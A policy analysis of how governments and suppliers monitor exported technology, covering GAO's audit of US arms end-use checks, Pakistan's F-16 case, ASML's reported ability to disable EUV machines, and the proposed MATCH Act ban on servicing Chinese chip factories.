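If a Blue Lantern check produces a bad result, the department can refuse a licence, remove a party from an existing one, put that party on the watch list or refer the case to its enforcement office. These measures typically affect a company or a single transaction, so they carry little political risk for Washington. Penalising an allied government, which may host American troops and have billions of dollars in orders outstanding, is a much bigger decision.

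### What happens after a report

GAO's 2025 report examined what the State Department does when it learns of a possible violation by a foreign government. The auditors covered the period from January 2019 to February 2025 and worked mainly from the Pentagon's log of incidents. They looked at 12 cases in detail, interviewed embassy staff at 10 posts and visited five countries. They chose the 12 cases to illustrate different kinds of case, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

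The log contained 158 incidents, 105 closed and 53 open. The State Department had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. For 76 of the 158 incidents, the log had no information about the status or findings of an investigation. It had some information about findings for 62 of the closed cases, but the department's conclusion was unclear in 30 of these, leaving 32 with a clear finding, or about a fifth of all incidents.

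The department may have settled other cases without updating the log, but it could not readily show that it had. It keeps no official records of whether it assessed incidents for reporting to Congress, and its officials searched old emails to answer the auditors' questions. They could document findings or actions for only two of the 12 sampled cases.

The department has told Congress about three violations since 2019. Two occurred in the same country, where a hostile non-state group was operating American-supplied vehicles, and the department reported both formally in writing. In the third, a buyer had failed to secure American equipment properly, and the department briefed Congress informally. It classed all three as "nonsubstantial", meaning that none made the buyer ineligible for further weapons.

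The law requires the State Department to report promptly to Congress when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials told GAO that they usually consider reporting only after confirming one. They also said that a country's past record would help them judge whether a new violation was substantial, though they do not keep consistent records of past violations.

GAO's individual cases give a better idea of how responses vary. It withholds the countries' names.

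| What officials learned | What followed |
|---|---|
| An adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile (2022) | The official responsible did not investigate; the log lists the case as closed in 2024 |
| An American military vehicle had allegedly reached a terrorist organisation (2020) | The official responsible had no memory of the report in 2025; the case was still open |
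| A buyer might have tampered with an American weapon (2023) | The investigation was unfinished in February 2025, while Washington considered supplying similar weapons |
| A buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes | The department found no violation, because the contract had not clearly limited the aircraft's use |
| A buyer had made an unauthorised transfer | The department paused security assistance and redirected millions of dollars |
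| A buyer had flown fighter jets from unapproved bases | The department found a security violation and wrote to the buyer |

The paused assistance shows that the United States does sometimes punish a buyer, but more often sales continued. American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries in GAO's sample while the incidents were under investigation. That figure overstates the problem, since an allegation is not proof and some breaches are trivial. But when an investigation takes years, officials decide on new sales without its findings.

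GAO made six recommendations for clearer reporting rules, deadlines and proper records. The State Department accepted all six, but GAO still listed every one as open in June 2026.

### Pakistan's F-16s

The jets at unapproved bases were probably Pakistan's. GAO's description matches a 2019 case that is unusually well documented because a State Department letter to the Pakistani air force became public.

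The United States halted F-16 deliveries to Pakistan in 1990 over the country's nuclear programme, but in 2006 it agreed to upgrade Pakistan's older F-16s and sell it new ones. It imposed strict conditions to keep the technology away from the Chinese technicians who worked at other Pakistani bases. CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare, writes that Pakistan could station the new and upgraded jets at only two bases and store their AMRAAM air-to-air missiles at only one. From about 2012, American security teams at both bases monitored compliance.

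On 27 February 2019, after an Indian air strike inside Pakistan, the two air forces clashed over Kashmir and Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21. The next day India displayed parts of an AMRAAM missile as proof that Pakistan had used its F-16s. Pakistan denied that any F-16 had taken part, according to Rediff (2019). *Pentagon Dismisses US Media Report on F-16 Count* (2019) reported that Pakistan's military spokesman later indicated that the jets might have been involved.

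American officials said little in public. The embassy in Islamabad was "seeking more information", according to a statement in Forecast International's *U.S. Investigating Alleged Pakistani Use of F-16s in Air Skirmish* (2019). The State Department later told an Indian newspaper that it does not comment on the details of monitoring agreements, according to remarks reproduced in The Quint.

India also said it had shot down an F-16, a claim that an inventory could test. In April the magazine *Foreign Policy* cited two unnamed American defence officials who said that US personnel had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, as Time reported. The Express Tribune's *US debunks Indian claims of shooting down PAF F-16* (2019) adds that Pakistan invited the count and that it took several weeks because some jets were not immediately available. The Pentagon then said it was "not aware" of any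 such investigation, according to ThePrint, so it is uncertain whether the count took place. Even an accurate count could not have shown whether the remaining jets had fought.

The private response came in August, when Andrea Thompson, then the under secretary of state for arms control, wrote to the head of Pakistan's air force. According to Dawn's *Document reveals official US position on F-16s* (2019), she called the movement of F-16s to unapproved bases "concerning and inconsistent with the F-16 Letter of Offer and Acceptance". CLAWS quotes her warning that such moves could give third parties access to sensitive American technology. DT Next's *US reprimanded Pakistan for misusing F16s* reports that she also complained about American access to the bases and the equipment there.

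The letter said Washington understood from Pakistan that the movements served "national defence objectives". It did not explicitly mention India's complaint about the dogfight. Diplomats and analysts cited by Dawn thought the omission was deliberate. They believed that formally acknowledging Pakistan's misuse of the jets would have triggered procedures for a reprimand that the Trump administration wanted to avoid.

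A less cynical explanation is that the bases were a clearer breach. American law permits the use of exported arms for legitimate self-defence, and an American ambassador had written in 2008 that the F-16s would help Pakistan deter India and respond to an attack without nuclear weapons. A charge that Pakistan had misused the aircraft by flying them against India would have been hard to sustain unless the contract forbade it. Both explanations may be true, and we cannot tell from the letter alone which mattered more.

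No public penalty followed. Washington had already suspended security assistance to Pakistan in January 2018, so it could not threaten that again. In July 2019, shortly before the letter, it approved a $125 million sale that would send 60 contractors to Pakistan to help oversee the F-16 programme. CLAWS interprets the sale as tighter control, but it also meant that American support for the fleet would continue.

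### Detection without punishment

Pakistan's case suggests that better monitoring does not necessarily improve compliance. The United States had security teams at the approved bases and knew by August at the latest that the jets had operated elsewhere. It had no penalty that it was willing to impose, so more inspectors would have added little.

Some of the reluctance comes from the inspectors. Embassy staff work with the same foreign officers all year, and a Pentagon official told GAO that some might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. Staff in four countries said they might first help the buyer fix a security problem. That is reasonable for a missing lock, but it also leaves the breach unrecorded.

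The legal penalty is so severe that it may also discourage officials from using it. Once the president or Congress determines that a violation is substantial, the buyer faces a ban, and the president must either accept the damage to the relationship or publicly certify an exception. Without a formal finding, officials have more freedom in how they respond. GAO found that officials might weigh the effect on foreign relations when judging whether a violation was substantial.

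Punishing a violation can also reduce the supplier's influence over the buyer. CLAWS expected that closer control of Pakistan's F-16s would make Pakistan rely more on the JF-17, a fighter it builds jointly with China. A supplier that cuts off a buyer may lose both future sales and its inspectors' access to the weapons it has already sold.

Quiet pressure may sometimes work where a public penalty would not. The letter may have persuaded Pakistan to return the jets to approved bases, though no public evidence shows whether it did. The case probably did little to deter other buyers, since the only published consequence of moving advanced fighters in a crisis was a reprimand six months later.

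### The 2026 arms transfer strategy

President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2026, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Department of War 90 days to write clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. It also told the State, War and Commerce departments to set up a group to coordinate their monitoring, and asked for a plan to reduce the "onerous" process by which buyers get permission to pass weapons on.

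The order says its changes to monitoring will improve compliance and reduce the risk of diversion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) instead presents the review of monitoring as a way to reduce delays and bureaucracy. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders U.S. Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the strategy puts commercial goals first and mostly implies lighter regulation.

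The Defense Security Cooperation Agency set out the resulting criteria in a memo of 13 May. Officials considering enhanced monitoring must weigh whether the loss of a weapon would expose critical military technology, compromise encrypted communications or give terrorists something easy to carry and hide, such as a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign each military request, and the services must review every year whether the items still need enhanced monitoring. The agency says the new rules will strengthen the programme. They could also shorten the list of monitored weapons, but outsiders will struggle to tell because the list is not public.

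For some sales, the memo allows further controls at the buyer's expense, including American custody of the weapons, frequent testing or electronic monitoring. Electronic monitoring somewhat resembles the location verification proposed for AI chips. With these controls, Washington could learn sooner that a weapon had moved. The criteria still concern lost secrets and stolen weapons and don't address how a buyer uses its arms in combat. Neither the order nor the memo sets a penalty for a violation.

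## Can ASML remotely disable its machines?

ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, monitors its most advanced machines much more closely than the Pentagon monitors exported missiles. It can reportedly also disable them remotely, but that claim comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it. There is much better evidence that the machines would fail, though more slowly, if ASML stopped supplying parts and engineers.

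These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML makes them, and each one sells for more than €200 million. Its biggest EUV customer is TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for firms such as Nvidia and Apple. In May 2024 a TSMC executive said the company made 99 per cent of the world's AI chips.

### What Bloomberg reported

That same month, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that both companies had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two people told Bloomberg that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had simulated an invasion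 to assess the risks.

The sources linked the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates that the machines need, according to the longer version of the article in the Bangkok Post. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not reply.

Some retellings went further than Bloomberg's report. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch in a machine, and that ASML itself had run the simulations. Bloomberg's sources described only an ability to disable machines remotely, which might just be the access ASML already uses for maintenance.

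ASML again declined to comment when the technology site TNW asked. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) cites ASML's website as saying that the company's software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems, and suggests that the code could well contain a kill switch. This is weak evidence, since software controls almost every modern factory machine, and TNW itself calls the capability uncertain.

Two days after the story broke, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. "It can be done," Wu replied, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He said that operators can remotely control and stop any machinery linked online. Wu was speaking generally about smart factories and did not say he knew of any arrangement with ASML.

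ASML, TSMC and the Dutch government do not appear to have confirmed or denied the report since. Their silence is hard to interpret. If the report was false, ASML had a reason to deny it, because a remote switch could worry its other customers. But it also had a reason not to deny it, if the story made Taiwan's factories look less attractive to Beijing.

### What the report leaves open

Bloomberg's sources left out most of what an engineer or a military planner would want to know.

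| Open question | What the sources said | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How would ASML stop a machine? | Only that the ability comes with servicing and updates | An occupier's engineers might get round a software lock, but could hardly repair damaged optics |
| Must the machine be online? | Nothing | An invader might cut the connection first |
| Could ASML undo the shut-off? | Nothing | TSMC would want to restart after a false alarm, and an occupier might try to force a restart |
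| Does it cover deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines? | They mentioned only EUV | A captured factory could go on using its older equipment |
| Who would give the order? | Nothing | Two companies and at least three governments might disagree |

Whether the shut-off would work in a war depends largely on the connection. If ASML has to send a command, the command must reach Taiwan before the fighting or the occupier breaks the link. ASML could avoid this problem with an authorisation that expires unless the company renews it, so a machine that lost contact would stop. But an ordinary network failure could then also halt one of the world's most valuable factories, so TSMC would have good reason to refuse such a system.

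It would also be hard to decide when to disable the machines, because a war over Taiwan might start with a blockade or a military exercise that escalated. If ASML disabled the machines early, it could interrupt the world's supply of advanced chips over a crisis that then passed, but if it waited until it was certain, it might lose its connection to them. Bloomberg's article does not say whether the company could act by itself or would need instructions from the Dutch, US or Taiwanese government.

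The question about DUV machines matters because they are still very useful. They use light of a longer wavelength than EUV machines and cannot print such fine detail in a single exposure, but a factory can get finer detail by printing several patterns on top of one another. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made seven-nanometre chips this way. The method is expensive and produces more defective chips. Even so, an invader who captured only TSMC's DUV machines in working order would gain a good deal of manufacturing capacity.

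### How an EUV machine depends on its maker

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second. The laser turns each droplet into a plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine needs a near-vacuum inside and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask that carries the chip's pattern, then focus a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer. The pattern forms in the wafer's coating of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.

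Even excellent mirrors absorb roughly 30 per cent of the light at each reflection. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, so a little dirt on the optics can noticeably slow production. Gilli and colleagues write that the machine must also keep its parts aligned within tolerances often smaller than an atom. Slight changes in temperature, vibration or position can ruin chips.

Engineers therefore have to calibrate and adjust the machine continuously. About 10,000 ASML support engineers work in customers' factories in twelve-hour shifts, day and night. They train for almost a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before they may work on a machine unsupervised. Much of their skill comes from experience and is hard to write down. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who felt a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have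 stopped at once.

Specialists abroad also help find faults. The machines continuously exchange data with ASML, according to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026). During the pandemic, TSMC's engineers used augmented-reality glasses to work with colleagues in the Netherlands and California.

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but they did not say which part fails first or how many days this takes. The machine's design suggests that the light source would cause trouble early. Its droplet generator handles molten tin under high pressure, and the mirror that collects the light sits close to the plasma, where tin can build up on it. Both need regular maintenance. Without proper calibration, the machine would probably also produce more and more defective chips for some time before it stopped.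 Missing software updates would presumably matter later, since the installed version would still run.

A factory might run out of photoresist before any part broke. A few companies, mostly Japanese, supply most of the photoresist for EUV production, and it has a limited shelf life. A replacement photoresist needs lengthy testing with the machine and with every production step around it. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm, makes almost all the equipment that applies photoresist. An occupier would need the cooperation of several foreign suppliers, and any one of them could halt production by refusing.

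How long the machines lasted would depend on TSMC's stocks and on who stayed to run them. Some customers, including TSMC, have contracts that let them do some routine maintenance themselves and access their own machines' systems. If enough of TSMC's staff cooperated with an occupier, willingly or not, they might keep some machines running by taking parts from others, as American squadrons do with F-35s. This would make the factory's stocks last longer, but there would be no obvious way to replace them.

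### Whom does the threat address?

ASML's reported remote shut-off is meant to stop an invader from using machines seized from TSMC, whereas a cut-off of F-35 support would target the air force that bought the jets. TSMC may therefore want the shut-off to work, since it would already have lost control of the machines and would have little reason to want them working for the invader.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point on CNN (2022) in July 2022. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, because an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable". He said they depend on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. Bloomberg later presented the remark as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. But Liu did not mention a switch, and an ordinary support cut-off would end everything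 he listed.

Taiwanese officials have made the same argument. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that the "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs even if China got hold of it, according to PhoneArena's *Former Trump official says if China invades Taiwan, the U.S. will destroy*. Asked what would happen if China tried to seize TSMC, the company's founder, Morris Chang, said there would be war and "everything would be destroyed", Taiwan News reported.

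All three men had an interest in persuading Beijing that the factories were not worth seizing, but they may still be right, and the account by Gilli and colleagues gives Liu's claim strong technical support. It is much less certain that the threat would deter an invasion. If Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, it may accept the loss of the factories. It might even see some benefit, since China's rivals would lose their main source of advanced chips, while Chinese customers made up only about 10 per cent of TSMC's business, according to Liu.

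Some American commentators have proposed a cruder version of the same threat. A 2021 article in a US Army War College journal suggested destroying TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that Beijing would decide a war was not worth fighting. Fortune (2023) called this "scorched earth" strategy one of the more outlandish plans. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the proposal overstates the importance of semiconductors in relations between China and Taiwan. It also warns that a policy of destroying an industry central to Taiwan's economy would help China sow distrust of the United States among the Taiwanese.

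A remote shut-off would do less harm than explosives, especially if ASML could reverse it. But it could cause some of the same distrust, because foreigners would control whether Taiwan's most important industry could operate. TSMC and ASML share an aim only if the shut-off is used against an invader. A future American or Dutch government might want to use it to pressure TSMC or Taiwan, and TSMC has no other supplier of EUV machines. There is no public evidence that anyone has made such a threat.

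### Does ASML know where its machines are?

In 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China, which has never been allowed to buy one. After Bloomberg reported the meetings on 19 June, ASML said it had never sent China an EUV machine, or any parts or equipment made specially for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

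After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". In it, ASML said that 314 EUV machines were in use and 26 had been decommissioned. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the document also said that ASML could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

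The administration has published no evidence for its suspicion. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment to China. They would not provide documents, and they did not say they had proof that a complete machine was in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded".

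The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating the allegation. Eight days later, he told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) that there were currently no grounds for enforcement action. He would not say what the US government had shared or give an opinion on ASML's statement.

ASML argues that its machines are so large and need servicing so constantly that it would be close to impossible to move one unnoticed, let alone operate it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Each weighs about 180 tonnes and has to travel in pieces on several aircraft. The argument is strongest for machines that are in use. If one lost its connection, ASML would not know where it had gone, but would know which factory to visit. The Pentagon's yearly count of missiles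 gives much slower warning.

ASML says it also knows the exact location of the 26 decommissioned machines. These are harder to track because a machine sends no data while it is switched off, so ASML presumably relies on its own records and on whoever now holds the equipment.

Parts are even harder to track than whole machines. ASML says its engineers handle the components it ships to customers, but its denial covers only what ASML itself sent to China. The Economist reports that many experts consider it highly unlikely that a whole machine reached China, while some believe that related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Such parts might help Chinese engineers trying to build their own machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips.

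Outsiders cannot verify much of this themselves. The location data comes from ASML, which would be badly embarrassed if a machine had gone missing, and the accusation comes from an administration that some European officials suspect of trying to pressure ASML to move business to America. Independent inspectors could settle most of the argument about complete machines by visiting all 340, but neither government has announced such a count.

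The dispute also bears on Bloomberg's report of a remote shut-off. ASML evidently has a data connection to its working EUV machines, which makes a stop command more plausible. But a connection that carries data out of a factory does not necessarily let commands in, and chipmakers guard their systems closely. When ASML defended itself in 2026, it cited the machines' weight, servicing and monitoring, but did not cite any ability to switch off a stolen one.

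ASML probably knows much less about its older equipment, which is more numerous and easier to resell. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024) records Dutch members of parliament questioning ministers about a news report that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML machines. China has hundreds of DUV machines, and the argument over them is about whether ASML should keep servicing them, which a bill in the US Congress would restrict.

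## What happens to chip factories when the supplier stops servicing them?

An established chip factory can keep running for years after some of its suppliers withdraw their engineers. The Chinese memory maker YMTC has done so since 2022. But YMTC mainly lost its American suppliers, and no major factory is publicly known to have managed for long without ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would leave several Chinese factories without ASML's support. Industry experts disagree about whether the factories' machines would then stop.

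### The American withdrawal of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued rules that required American companies, citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. For flash memory, which phones and computers use for storage, the threshold was 128 layers, which YMTC, based in Wuhan, had already reached.

Within a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, had stopped supporting the machines they had installed at YMTC, paused new installations and started to pull out their staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules.

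YMTC, which makes flash chips, was badly exposed to a cutoff by American suppliers. A flash chip stores data in a tall stack of thin layers, so the factory has to deposit the layers and then etch narrow holes through them. American firms had most of the market for both deposition and etching tools, and for the instruments that check the results, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

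In December the US government also put YMTC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which made it much harder for the company to buy new machines and parts. The market research firm TrendForce predicted that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. Apple shelved a plan to use YMTC's chips. The South China Morning Post reported that YMTC was laying off about a tenth of its staff, and later reported that the company had started a project to make advanced memory with Chinese equipment.

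TrendForce's prediction was wrong. In early 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they are made, found a YMTC chip on sale with about 270 layers, up from 232 in the company's best chips when the rules came in. The U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) still names YMTC among the companies trying to make advanced chips, three and a half years after the Americans left.

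CXMT, China's main maker of working memory for computers, has grown even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a projection that CXMT will process about 350,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020.

This evidence doesn't show how much YMTC lost. It might have grown faster with American help. The blacklisting came only ten weeks after the withdrawal, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing engineers from the effect of losing new machines. YMTC could also get help from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, including ASML.

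Fujian Jinhua, a younger Chinese memory maker, fared much worse after Washington blacklisted it in October 2018, when it was still preparing for mass production. American engineers left, its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint work, and the project stalled within months. YMTC probably did better largely because its staff had already been running their machines for years when they lost American help.

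### Dutch licences for parts and updates

The Netherlands still lets ASML's engineers work in Chinese factories but can stop much of what they do. Immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, print finer detail by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML needs a licence to ship the more advanced models to China. The Dutch licensing rules also cover spare parts and software updates for controlled machines, so the government could let a machine deteriorate by refusing a licence for a part it needs.

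Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines in China that they could no longer sell there. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service equipment in factories that make advanced chips. Servicing in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so the American firms have a commercial grievance, and their government is also worried about Chinese chips.

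### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both chambers introduced versions of the bill in April 2026. The House text as introduced covers every immersion machine, however old or slow, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It also covers other equipment that US officials decide China cannot yet make in volume and at comparable quality.

The bill's servicing ban applies to any factory in China that makes advanced chips, except for existing plants that foreign companies own and run. It also applies to every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, whatever they make there, and to Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools. A factory would still be covered after being sold, because the ban extends to any facility that one of these companies has ever owned.

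The bill defines "servicing" broadly to include repairs, calibration, fault diagnosis, software updates, training and even the sharing of good maintenance practice, whether in person or remotely.

The House text gives allied governments time to impose the same controls themselves.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | US officials start negotiating with allies that make the equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan |
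| 60 days | Officials list the machines and factories covered |
| 90 days | Officials tell Congress which allies have not acted, and what incentives might persuade them |
| 150 days | Officials certify that all the allies have matched US controls, or impose controls on exports from those that have not |
| Up to 240 days | Latest deadline, if officials use a single waiver for allies that are already taking concrete steps |
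| 5 years | The Act expires |

If an ally refused, Washington would claim jurisdiction over machines made there. Under the House text, American law covers a foreign machine with any controlled American content. It can also cover a machine because it contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. ChinaTalk writes that if ASML or Tokyo Electron defied the controls, the United States could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology.

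ChinaTalk cites a similar attempt in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions a few months later. The Dutch and Japanese have had far more warning this time, and they have already accepted some American claims of this kind to stop smuggling.

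The bill is better designed to put pressure on allies than on China. An allied government can get the American controls lifted by adopting the controls itself, and officials must reimpose them if it later backs out. China has no such option, and a Chinese factory that lost its servicing could only wait for the law to expire, so the cut-off would give Beijing no specific reason to change its policy. ChinaTalk considers this an advantage because American negotiators could tell their Chinese counterparts that they had no control over the matter.

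Sources disagree about how the House and Senate texts differ. ChinaTalk says the two are identical in substance, though the Senate puts more emphasis on incentives for allies and the House is more willing to coerce them. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, attributes the servicing ban only to the Senate version. The House text contained a servicing ban when it was introduced, so if the engineer is right, the House must have dropped or narrowed it later.

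### The bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version, and the Senate's version was attached to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a contested measure to one improves its chances of becoming law. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and the two chambers had to agree on a final text.

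*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three chip-export bills to the final package. The most prominent would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act was less certain to be included. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the act was too broad and might slip to the following year if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it.

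His prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls together.

It is hard to tell how much the Trump administration wants the bill. The Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a senior European official who said the White House had described it as Congress's own initiative. But in August TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) relayed a Dutch news report that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for almost the same restrictions. Both may be true, since a threat from Congress would help American diplomats press the Dutch.

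### Would the machines stop?

Nearly all of China's advanced chipmaking depends on immersion machines, because ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines there. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* says that the installed ASML machines produce every advanced chip China makes, and that a servicing ban would directly affect those machines.

The bill's sponsors expect it to hold back Chinese production. Senator Jim Risch presents it as a way to protect a technological lead in the AI competition with China, according to Wccftech's *China's Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. The sponsors have an interest in describing their bill as effective, but Bernstein, an investment research firm with less of a political stake, similarly concludes that a freeze on maintenance and repairs would effectively cap China's capacity to make advanced chips,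 according to *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*.

A cap is a fairly modest prediction, since a factory could stop growing and still make as many chips as before. ChinaTalk mentions a much stronger one, that all the machines would be inoperable within a year, but attributes it only to "some experts" and gives no calculation. It does explain that a quick decline is conceivable because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns.

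The engineers who service ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are mostly Chinese and recruited locally. Toolmakers also commonly hire subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese firms. If the two companies left, their former engineers could keep fixing the same machines for a new employer, probably for more money. A few specialised jobs need people from the Netherlands or elsewhere, so some faults would be much harder to fix.

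A lack of parts would be a bigger problem than a lack of service staff. A DUV machine gets its light from an excimer laser, a gas laser that needs regular replacement. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether they could still deliver lasers for a machine that ASML may not touch. The House text seems stricter than that, at least for the named companies, because it would also prohibit exporting any item containing American technology to their factories. Whether the lasers still arrived would then depend on enforcement.

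Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might provide what the original supplier no longer does. Unauthorised suppliers, which make parts from leaked designs, are also common in the industry and may do well with simple parts. But according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese substitutes are believed to be weak in light sources and precision optics, and an immersion machine needs both to print.

No independent estimate of how fast output would fall appears to be public. The rate would depend largely on which parts run out. Suppose, for illustration, that factories had to strip one in ten of their immersion machines for parts every year to keep the rest running. A fleet of 350 would fall to 315 after one year and to about 207 after five. China would make fewer advanced chips each year but could go on making them for a long time. If factories instead ran out of a part that every machine uses up, such as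 a laser component, stripping machines would help little, and the whole fleet could stop within a year or two.

Losing service would also affect chipmakers before any machine stopped. SMIC's seven-nanometre chips need several printed patterns to line up very precisely, so poor calibration could reduce output of its best chips well before it affected simpler ones.

### Fouquet's argument

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the company's machines in China to keep running even if it stops servicing them. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha, reports his November 2026 discussion of export controls with Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, at an event held by the news company Semafor. Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, somebody else would immediately start servicing the machines under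 another brand. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, and that the factories kept working normally after official servicing ended.

Guancha's headline has him saying that Chinese factories could run normally without ASML's maintenance, but his reported words were only that the machines would not necessarily stop.

In Guancha's account, Fouquet did not name the other toolmakers, but the obvious examples are the American firms that withdrew in 2022. Their experience may not apply to ASML. ChinaTalk judges that in etching and deposition, Chinese companies are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so they had plenty of people who understood the abandoned tools. It considers lithography the exception, and writes that if ASML's machines failed, that might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

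He also argued that ASML learns what condition a machine is in by servicing it, and would lose control of the equipment if it left. The House bill makes this loss more likely because its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis. ASML might have to end its data connection to the machines even if the customer wanted to keep it. The US government would then know less about what Chinese factories were doing with the machines.

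How much Washington would lose if servicing stopped is less clear. ASML's engineers can see whether a machine is running and how well, but they do not work for any government, and their presence has not stopped SMIC from using immersion machines to make seven-nanometre chips. As with the Pentagon's inspections of exported missiles, someone still has to act on what the engineers learn.

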